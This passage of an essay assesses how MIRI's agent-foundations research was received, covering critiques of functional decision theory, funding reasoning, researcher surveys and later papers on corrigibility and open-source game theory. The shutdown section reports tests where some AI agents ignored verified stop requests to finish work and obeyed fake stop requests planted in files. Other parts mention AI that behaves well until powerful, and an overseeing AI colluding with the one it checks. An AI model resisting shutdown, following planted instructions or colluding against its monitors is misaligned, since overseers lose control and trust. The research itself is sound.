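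A longer defence by Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), did worse. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, refereed it for a journal and recommended major revisions. The paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz explained his recommendation in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He granted that the paper made a significant point, but criticised its clarity, its handling of the existing literature and its arguments.

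He also thought the theory was wrong. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory he should have children. But he already exists, whatever he chooses. A man who follows causal decision theory in the same position has no children and a much better life.

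In one reply, a writer who goes by Heighn on the rationalist site LessWrong changes the example so that the father followed whatever theory the son follows. Causal decision theorists then tend not to be born, and followers of functional decision theory do better. That is true of the new example, but it doesn't change the result in Schwarz's original one.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, gave a starker example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A person must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, predicted that the person would take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and the bomb is in plain view in the left-hand box. The person is alone in the universe and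 will never face a predictor again. Under functional decision theory, the person should still take the left-hand box.

MacAskill thought that no theory of rational choice could recover from this. He argued that people who know exactly what each option will bring them should take the better one. Abram Demski, who had joined MIRI, and others defended the theory in the comments. The usual defence is to judge the choice as a policy, before anyone knows what the predictor did. Someone who always takes the right-hand box pays $100 every time, while someone who always takes the left-hand box pays nothing and dies only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Before the prediction, taking the left-hand box is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). MacAskill's reader can accept this arithmetic and still ask why someone looking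 at a bomb should care about it.

MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when an ordinary one would not, and omits it when an ordinary one would show it. The calculator might be doing different sums, or the same sums in another notation, and its wiring does not determine which. Soares and Fallenstein had listed a version of this problem among their open questions in 2014.

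These criticisms affect the weight of Dewey's counterexample because he had relied partly on the absence of good objections, and capable philosophers produced two sets of them within about two years. If the decision theory is less clearly a success than he believed, it is also a less convincing example of good work that experts overlooked, which makes his inference from the shortage of advocates for HRAD slightly safer. However, Schwarz's complaints about clarity and literature are what one would expect if poor communication was part of the trouble, as Dewey had suggested. Schwarz read the work closely and saw something significant in it, but because he rejected it, he would add nothing to a count of advocates.

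### A rival with fewer critics

The research that took Dewey from 20% to 10% would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Dewey thought such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps people had endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and check with people more often. He did not think it would have to imitate human judgement perfectly. Christiano had argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess they would disapprove of being killed. A system with a slightly wrong idea of human preferences would still ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they could correct it.

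In response to MIRI's worry about unforeseen problems, Dewey argued that if a lack of basic understanding exposes people to many such problems, some will probably appear in earlier and weaker systems. Researchers who care about alignment can then notice them and turn to HRAD if it would help. He expected exceptions, such as a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, pointed out that this argument is much weaker if AI advances suddenly, though he thought that unlikely. In that case there may be only one chance to get the design right, and a more principled method would look better. Dewey was not ready to accept that HRAD was the more principled of the two.

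The 75% was not an estimate of the chance that learning from humans would succeed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted Christiano as giving about an even chance that his own approach could possibly work, whereas MIRI's position was "obviously not". Dewey would have been more confident, but little work existed on the subject, his arguments were loose, and parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be needed to make learned reasoning reliable.

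Dai thought that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's partly because fewer people had criticised it. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Several people, including some at MIRI, had looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms, so each person might know of one objection and think it manageable without realising how many others there were. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to use it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

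Christiano agreed with the basic point. He replied that his approach was also more concrete, since he was already writing code that people could criticise, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Dewey accepted that there was "something to" Dai's complaint but did not change his view. He had found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than anything beyond the basic case for HRAD, even though Christiano was the only person giving them.

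Dai also had an explanation for that. An approach is easy to understand until someone raises a problem with it, and becomes complicated once its defenders have to answer. For example, if a human overseer forbids an AI to use some powerful but dangerous technique, its developers must explain how it will keep up with competitors that use the technique freely. MIRI had been through many more of these conversations. Dai also took comments that Christiano had added to a March 2016 post as a sign that Christiano had come to think his approach was harder by the end of that year.

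According to Dai, Christiano seemed to be the only person working on his approach, yet Dewey thought it considerably more promising than HRAD. He evidently did not hold a shortage of advocates against it. There were good reasons to treat the two differently, since Christiano's proposal was newer and much closer to what machine-learning researchers already did. (Training on human demonstrations and feedback later became routine for language models, in a looser form than Dewey described.) But these reasons also suggest that the number of advocates depends heavily on an idea's age and its distance from current practice, which is what MIRI's defenders had been saying about HRAD.

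### Why he still wanted some of it funded

A 10% chance of being very helpful is not enough to determine how much money a research programme should get. Dewey considered three other factors, and researchers' enthusiasm is relevant to two of them.

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's current funding for technical AI safety to come from building the field, which meant increasing the number of people who know both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI very well. HRAD was significantly less useful for this because few AI researchers supported it. Their lack of enthusiasm therefore counted against HRAD for two separate reasons. It was a sign that the work might not be very good, and unpopular work attracts fewer people to the field. The second reason would have applied even if Dewey had known that HRAD was excellent.

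But the lack of enthusiasm was also a reason to pay for the work. Researchers and other funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment research, so if it did prove important, Open Philanthropy's money would have made more of a difference. A simple formula, which is not Dewey's, puts the considerations together:

value of a grant = p × r × B + F

Here p is the chance that the research will help, r is the share of it that would not happen without the grant, B is the benefit if it helps, and F is the value of building the field. Greater enthusiasm raises p and F but lowers r. Suppose a popular programme has a 30% chance of helping, and only a fifth of the funded work depends on the grant. The first part of its value, p × r × B, is then 0.3 × 0.2 × B, or 6% of B. For a neglected programme with a 10% chance of helping, where four fifths of the work depends on the grant, that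 part is 8% of B. With these invented numbers, the neglected programme is worth more until the funder adds F. Since Dewey thought F was most of the value, it makes sense that he was significantly more enthusiastic about funding other technical work.

The third consideration was that MIRI could expand its HRAD work as soon as it had more money, while other technical safety projects had taken a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well as funding.

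Dewey also gave considerable weight to MIRI's own confidence. After five years of conversations with its researchers, he considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the risks of AI. They were much more optimistic about HRAD than he was, and he thought it would be a mistake to give them a chance as low as 1% of being closer to the truth.

Dewey therefore wanted enough HRAD work to continue for people to learn whether it applied to advanced AI, and for other AI researchers to come across it and perhaps become its advocates. This partly addresses the problem that, when funders choose grants by popularity, unfunded research stays obscure and its obscurity becomes a reason not to fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for giving HRAD this chance and was ambivalent about funding its growth. One commenter suspected he would have said the same if MIRI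 had been half or twice as large. The commenter proposed ignoring MIRI's size and asking how many people should work on something with a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing a catastrophe, and answered, "as many as are available."

That answer leaves out what the same people could achieve elsewhere, which was the point of Dewey's comparison with other research. But he does seem to have based his view of the right size more on MIRI's size at the time than on any calculation. By October Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI, partly because one outstanding researcher had praised logical induction. Dewey had written that who advocated HRAD and why would matter more to him than how many people did, and the new reviewer's standing met at least the first of these criteria.

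## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Dewey had no figures for how many people advocated HRAD or how many researchers had read the work. A survey could supply both by asking a large sample of machine-learning researchers whether they know MIRI's formal work and what they think of it. No such survey has come to light from 2025, 2026 or earlier years. Surveyors have asked researchers when they expect AI to outperform people, how likely it is to cause a disaster and whether society should do more safety research, but apparently not what they think of logical uncertainty or agent foundations.

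The surveys of machine-learning researchers in general that come closest to measuring enthusiasm for MIRI's formal work cover which safety ideas they know, which introductions to the subject they like and how much they care about the problem. Specialists have answered somewhat closer questions, and in *Expert Survey* (2025) they favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work.

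### Which ideas researchers know

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how well AI experts know the vocabulary of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the project. These percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, so about 25 respondents probably didn't state their occupation, and there were only about eight safety researchers.

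Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the concepts came from AI safety: the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal by Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to reflect.

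| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The "know a little" column is the difference between the two figures Field gives for each concept. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it, while 37% knew at least a little. The share who had heard of it must be higher still if any of the other 63% chose "heard of it". The discussion section makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8% where the correct figure is at least 23%. Even with these corrections, most of the experts knew next to nothing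 about either idea.

None of the eight concepts is part of agent foundations as MIRI's critics and reviewers discussed it. Coherent extrapolated volition is the closest in origin, but it concerns what a system should value, which is not an HRAD topic. A logician could know logical induction thoroughly without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition. Familiarity with the concept is still a rough guide to exposure, because anyone can grasp the proposal in a minute, and it would be surprising if more of these researchers had read MIRI's long paper on logical induction.

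It is also quite normal for researchers not to know a specialised idea. The other four concepts in the survey came from ordinary machine learning. One was Markov random fields, a standard way of representing how variables depend on one another, and 41% of respondents (44% of academics) had never heard of them or had only heard of them. This unfamiliarity is not evidence that respondents had examined the idea and rejected it.

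People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed with nearly the same claim, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. A survey that asked about "Vingean reflection" would have the same problem, since a researcher might have thought hard about programs that rewrite themselves without ever coming across MIRI's term.

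Despite some respondents' unfamiliarity with the vocabulary, Field reports that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions about catastrophic risks, at least a fifth of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are consistent, but newspapers could write opposite headlines depending on which figure they chose.

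In a less noticed result that bears more directly on MIRI, only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this, in a phrase borrowed from MIRI's Rob Bensinger, as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The technical advisers of 2016 had doubted HRAD most if deep learning soon led to transformative AI, an assumption that most respondents did not endorse. If the respondents had no interest in agent foundations, most of them must have had some other reason, and the simplest candidate is that they had never come across it.

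Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

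The survey included a small experiment on this point. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. One passage was by Stuart Russell and two were by other writers who warn about new technology. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions enough to rule out chance. This result fits MIRI's complaint that brief exposure does not persuade people, but it would also be expected if respondents understood the arguments and rejected them.

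Familiarity with AI alignment in general has probably increased. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in early 2022. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of them had heard of alignment. In Field's later sample, 67% knew at least a little about it. The samples differ, and Field's included some safety researchers, but 70% of the academics in it also knew at least a little. Some of Gates's interviewees thought alignment was important and planned to work on it. Others were reluctant because they felt unqualified or wanted to see more literature first, which are not judgements on the merit of any particular theory.

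### Readable introductions

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested introductory readings on 28 researchers chosen at random from those who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The researchers rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2016, ranked first. A talk by Gates and an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sam Bowman followed, then pieces by Russell and by John Schulman of OpenAI. The respondents tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which were popular among effective altruists. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for authors who did AI research, and they complained about philosophy, speculation and too much emphasis on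 existential risk.

These preferences may not explain the reception of MIRI's work, because the pilot's respondents read introductions to a problem rather than theorems. MIRI's papers are highly technical but contain little machine learning, so it isn't clear whether the respondents would have liked them. The external reviewers who did read MIRI's theorems in 2016 made mostly technical complaints.

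The ratings may also reflect who wrote each piece. One reader of the results pointed out that people tend to call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger, and proposed repeating the test with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Gates was not an AI researcher and still did better than Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook. (The respondents knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have helped.)

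Another reader noticed that Steinhardt's posts said little about alignment and hardly anything controversial. They may have been rated highest because they gave sceptics less to disagree with. If so, the rating shows that researchers enjoyed the posts, but not that the posts made anyone more interested in alignment, let alone in a mathematical theory of it.

### Concern about the problem

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much larger surveys, with questions that hardly change from year to year. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it wrote to authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. It ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote the AI Impacts *FAQ* in October 2025.

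About half of the respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable system will pursue the goals it has, and may completely sacrifice something people care about if those goals leave it out. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is also MIRI's central concern, so the answers are a fair measure of how many researchers take it seriously. Of the 1,322 who answered, 41% called this problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Only 14% thought it unimportant or not a real problem.

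AI Impacts next asked how valuable it is to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Although 54% rated the problem as very important or higher, only 31% said that working on it was more valuable, while 39% said equally valuable and 30% said less. Some may have thought it too early to start, and others may have thought the problem too hard, since 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI.

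Concern about alignment is therefore different from wanting people to work on it now, and neither amounts to interest in agent foundations. An interested researcher would also have to believe that a theory of ideal reasoning is a sensible way to attack the problem and that MIRI's version of the theory is promising. A respondent who answered "among the most important problems in the field" could consistently reject either belief, as Christiano partly did.

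Concern about AI safety has also grown. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared three editions of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nobody asked the same people about agent foundations, so the surveys don't show whether interest in it rose, fell or stayed close to zero.

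The question about priorities gave examples of safety research. One of them, "AI-specific formal verification research", is the closest AI Impacts came to naming formal work, but Soares and Fallenstein had left program verification out of their agenda. The other examples included making models easier to interpret, long-term existential risk and policy. A respondent who wanted much more safety research might have had any of these in mind. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models. It made no difference to the answers, which suggests that people were responding to the general idea of safety research and paying little attention to the list.

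Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but researchers seem to have become more worried. Neither result shows what they think of agent foundations, because a researcher who wants to stop frontier development may consider it the best use of the time gained or may never have heard of it.

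### How few informed answers a survey would collect

Suppose that someone did ask about agent foundations by name, in a survey the size of Field's. As a stand-in for the unknown level of exposure, take the 23% who knew at least a little about coherent extrapolated volition. That is 23% of 111, or about 26 people who could hold an informed view. Suppose that half of them think the work is promising. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p among n people is

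1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 26, the margin of error is 19 percentage points. True approval among informed researchers could easily be anywhere from 31% to 69%, so the survey cannot show whether most of them admire the theory or dismiss it. If only respondents who know at least a fair amount count as informed, their share drops to 8%, or nine people, and the margin grows to 33 points.

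The other 85 respondents would also distort the result if the form had no "I don't know this work" option and they all answered that the work was not promising. The published approval figure would then be 12% (13 of 111), which would look like strong disapproval from the field, even though half of the respondents who knew the work had approved of it.

In a survey as large as that of AI Impacts, which had 2,778 respondents, 23% would be 639 people, and the margin of error would fall to 4 points. But exposure to MIRI's papers may be far lower than 23%. If it were 2%, a survey of that size would find only about 56 informed people, and the margin would be 13 points.

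A larger survey does not correct for bias in who replies. Suppose 300 researchers know the work well, and 100 of them think it promising. If 20% of those 100 answer the survey but only 10% of the other 200 do, there will be 20 answers from each group. Measured approval would be 50%, when the true figure is 33%. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would produce the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Such a difference in response rates is quite plausible, because people who admire a neglected theory have an obvious reason to answer a survey about it.

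Critics have raised the same worry about the existing surveys. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate (Field's was about 10%), since researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened it. The AI Impacts *FAQ* gives a fairly good answer. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and most respondents could earn $50. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit in annoyance when the questions turned to extinction.

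Grace also checked the answers of respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So an excess of people who were already worried cannot explain that figure.

The check is less reassuring about other questions. In the 2022 data, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more likely to want safety research prioritised, so if they were over-represented, the 70% is probably a little too high. The check would not work at all for agent foundations, because removing the enthusiasts would also remove most of the people who had read the logical induction paper. Respondents who have hardly thought about logical induction have no opinion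 of it worth collecting, even though they could guess at the probability of extinction without having thought much about that.

Wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, yet respondents gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. Even for the first event, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

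Answers to questions about a research programme that few people know would probably be at least as sensitive to wording. Asked "Is MIRI's work promising?", respondents might give their opinion of MIRI. Asked "Would it help to understand how an ideal agent should reason?", many people would say yes without wanting anybody to spend a career on it. A respondent might also admire logical induction as mathematics, expect it to be no use for today's neural networks and be unsure about later systems. That person could truthfully answer yes, no or don't know if asked simply whether it is promising.

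## Citations and later work by machine-learning researchers

How researchers use a theory may reveal more than their answers to a survey would. A citation count doesn't distinguish an extension of one of MIRI's theorems from a passing mention, so someone has to read the later papers to see how researchers used MIRI's work.

Six works by MIRI's researchers and their collaborators are a reasonable place to start:

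- *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a preprint about programs that cooperate after proving things about each other.
- *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), from a workshop at AAAI, a major AI conference.
- *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), from the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.
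- *Logical Induction* (2016), a preprint with a short conference version.
- *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a series of forum posts and then a preprint, about agents that are part of the world they reason about.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), also forum posts and a preprint, about the danger that training produces a system with goals of its own.

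Only the grain-of-truth paper appeared in full in the main programme of a leading AI conference. Researchers who follow their field through its conferences were unlikely to come across the others, so low citation counts for those papers would partly reflect where MIRI published. A high count for *Risks from Learned Optimization* would be weak evidence of interest in a theory of ideal reasoning, because that paper is about the products of machine learning.

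### From a shutdown button to shutdown tests

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function, or numerical ranking of outcomes, that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed its shutdown button. The agent should also have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and it should pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it built. The researchers could not show that any of their proposals met all these requirements, and when MIRI announced the paper, it said the problem was still "wide-open".

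Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, then worked with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind on agents that learn from reward. Such an agent may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward, and in 2016 the two studied how to prevent this. Orseau, a machine-learning researcher, thus took up MIRI's question, but he did so with someone who had helped pose it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley studied MIRI's question of how to make a robot let people switch it off, but used different mathematics, modeling the problem as a game. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person can tell good plans from bad ones,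 waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot has an incentive not to disable its off switch. This incentive depends on the robot being unsure what the person wants.

Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to MIRI's criteria for corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which appeared at an AAAI workshop in January 2026. The paper first generalises MIRI's results on why agents resist shutdown. Suppose shutdown earns an agent nothing, while another action lets it permanently set its own reward to more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximises its total reward will tamper with its reward, so no reward function can meet all of MIRI's criteria in every environment of this kind.

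Nayebi therefore replaced the single reward with five scores of decreasing weight. The heaviest rewards the agent for waiting for human approval, and the lightest rewards it for doing its task. If the weights are α₁ to α₅ and task rewards lie between −B and B, one of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

Waiting raises the first score from −1 to 1, a gain of 2α₁. The agent could gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ by lying, disturbing its surroundings and doing its task better, and the condition keeps this below 2α₁, so the agent waits. The designers reward the agent for waiting, so this result is less surprising than it may sound, and they would still have to get a neural network to adopt the scores. (Nayebi bounds the chance of failure if the network learns them with small errors.) But Nayebi clearly uses MIRI's work, because MIRI's criteria are the specification that the theorem has to meet.

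Tests on real models are less closely related to the 2015 paper. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then recorded each model's response. The model could check a signature to see whether the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the share of responses that did not comply was 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% on three sets of tasks. The highest rate for any one model on a single set was 11.7%. Some models continued even after verifying the request, and explained that their work was unfinished.

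The 11.7% rose to 47.5% without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed nearly all the real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. MIRI's idealised button leaves out the problem of knowing who is pressing it.

These tests measure roughly the first of MIRI's criteria, shutting down when asked, but use none of MIRI's mathematics. Biyani and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as background in a list of eight theoretical works. One of the group works at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and another is Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had already written about the shutdown problem. The citation is therefore poor evidence that MIRI's idea had reached new people.

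### Agents that predict one another

The grain-of-truth problem arises when players learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might be using, and each plays the best reply to what they expect. Each will come to predict the other accurately if the other's real strategy is on their list. But Alice's best reply may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his own best reply may change to one that is missing from Alice's list, and so on. The problem is to find a list that contains the best replies it gives rise to.

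MIRI's solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by randomly answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced these oracles in 2015, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them the next year to build a suitable list.

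Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues took this further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Most of them work at Google, and one is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. The 2016 solution covered agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. Meulemans and colleagues wanted agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and they cite Demski and Garrabrant for this idea of embedded agency.

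Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the same prisoner's dilemma as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator), suppose the agent believes that the other player will make the same move as it does with probability q, whichever move that is. Cooperating is then worth 2q on average and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above 3/4. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. MIRI had developed a different theory, functional decision theory, for the same puzzle.

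Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent which favours simple hypotheses will expect some similarity of this kind, because a world with two agents that run nearly the same program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated agents.

They call reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction", extend them to agents that predict themselves, and then build an alternative. They object that when a program never finishes, a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to either output. Their own oracle leaves that probability out, but then all the agents must start from the same prior beliefs, and none can plan infinitely far ahead.

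Of the later papers discussed here from outside MIRI, this one uses MIRI's mathematics most substantially, and it came from a large AI company about ten years after the original. But Hutter had worked on ideal agents of this sort since 2000, and Leike had been his doctoral student, so the idea spread through a small group already interested in such questions. No computer can run these agents exactly. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to current AI models, which also predict actions and observations together, but that resemblance does not amount to a training method.

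### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists studied programs that read each other's code before MIRI did. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be stable in a single prisoner's dilemma if each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Such a program will defect even against a copy with one extra space in its code. Bárász and colleagues removed this weakness with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

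Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, explains why they cooperate, a result that Levine finds "deeply surprising":

1. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it is looking for and cooperate, so φ is true. The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this whole "if" statement.
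3. By a theorem of Martin Löb, if those axioms prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", they also prove φ.
4. So φ has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot may search forever for a proof, so Andrew Critch, who worked at MIRI, devised a version that gives up after checking every proof up to length k. Two copies still cooperate if k is large enough, and Levine poses how large it must be as an open problem. Levine also thinks logical induction could help here by giving a program a sensible degree of confidence in its opponent before either has found a proof.

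*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) brought open-source game theory to Stuart Russell's part of the field and posed ten open problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled an open question about how two programs would play each other. One defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the other cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The paper also formalizes the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Bernhard Schölkopf, a prominent machine-learning researcher, is a coauthor.

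Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation rather than hope for it, because if developers set one AI system to check another, cooperation between the two is collusion. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other, which suggests that developers should control what such systems can find out. The motive is new, but the argument still relies on Löb's theorem, so the paper makes real use of the mathematics that MIRI brought to the subject.

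Other researchers have kept the setting but dropped the proofs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study programs that run their opponent's code and respond to the result. Each program has a small probability ε of acting without simulating, which stops two programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 5%, a chain of simulations between two programs lasts about 20 runs on average. With three programs, each run starts an average of 1.9 more, and the total can grow without limit unless the programs coordinate. The researchers also suggest that the "programs" could be prompts that people write for language models.

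In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first checked that models could understand such code. The best model, given 239 strategies with the descriptive names removed, judged correctly 88% of the time whether a strategy would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. They then had a model write programs for repeated games, with access to the opponent's code. The programs analysed that code most in the first round and relied much more on the history of play afterwards. They mention the 2014 paper in one sentence about related work and leave formal verification for others to try.

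In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the strategies are written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. The paper cites FairBot as a predecessor, but it also mentions a 2013 tournament in which analysing other programs proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. People who work with language models have a practical reason to prefer simulation or plain reading, however good the theorem is. The idea of programs that read each other has spread quite widely, but Tennenholtz had it first, and MIRI's contribution has mostly stayed in the theoretical papers.

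### Similar questions by another route

Machine-learning researchers have also arrived at questions like MIRI's without starting from its papers. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

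The proof includes a way to extract the model. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed with an unknown probability P. Someone offers it a choice between two goals: make 100 attempts of which at most r succeed, or make 100 of which more than r succeed. A capable robot will choose the second goal when r is small and the first when r is large. If it switches at about r = 30, then P is about 30%. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a complete model of how the environment responds. The error in each probability is at most

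√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 9.2 points. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a model at all.

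The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained, but it assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that see only part of their environment and that do well on average rather than on every goal. The grain-of-truth paper had appeared at the same conference ten years earlier.

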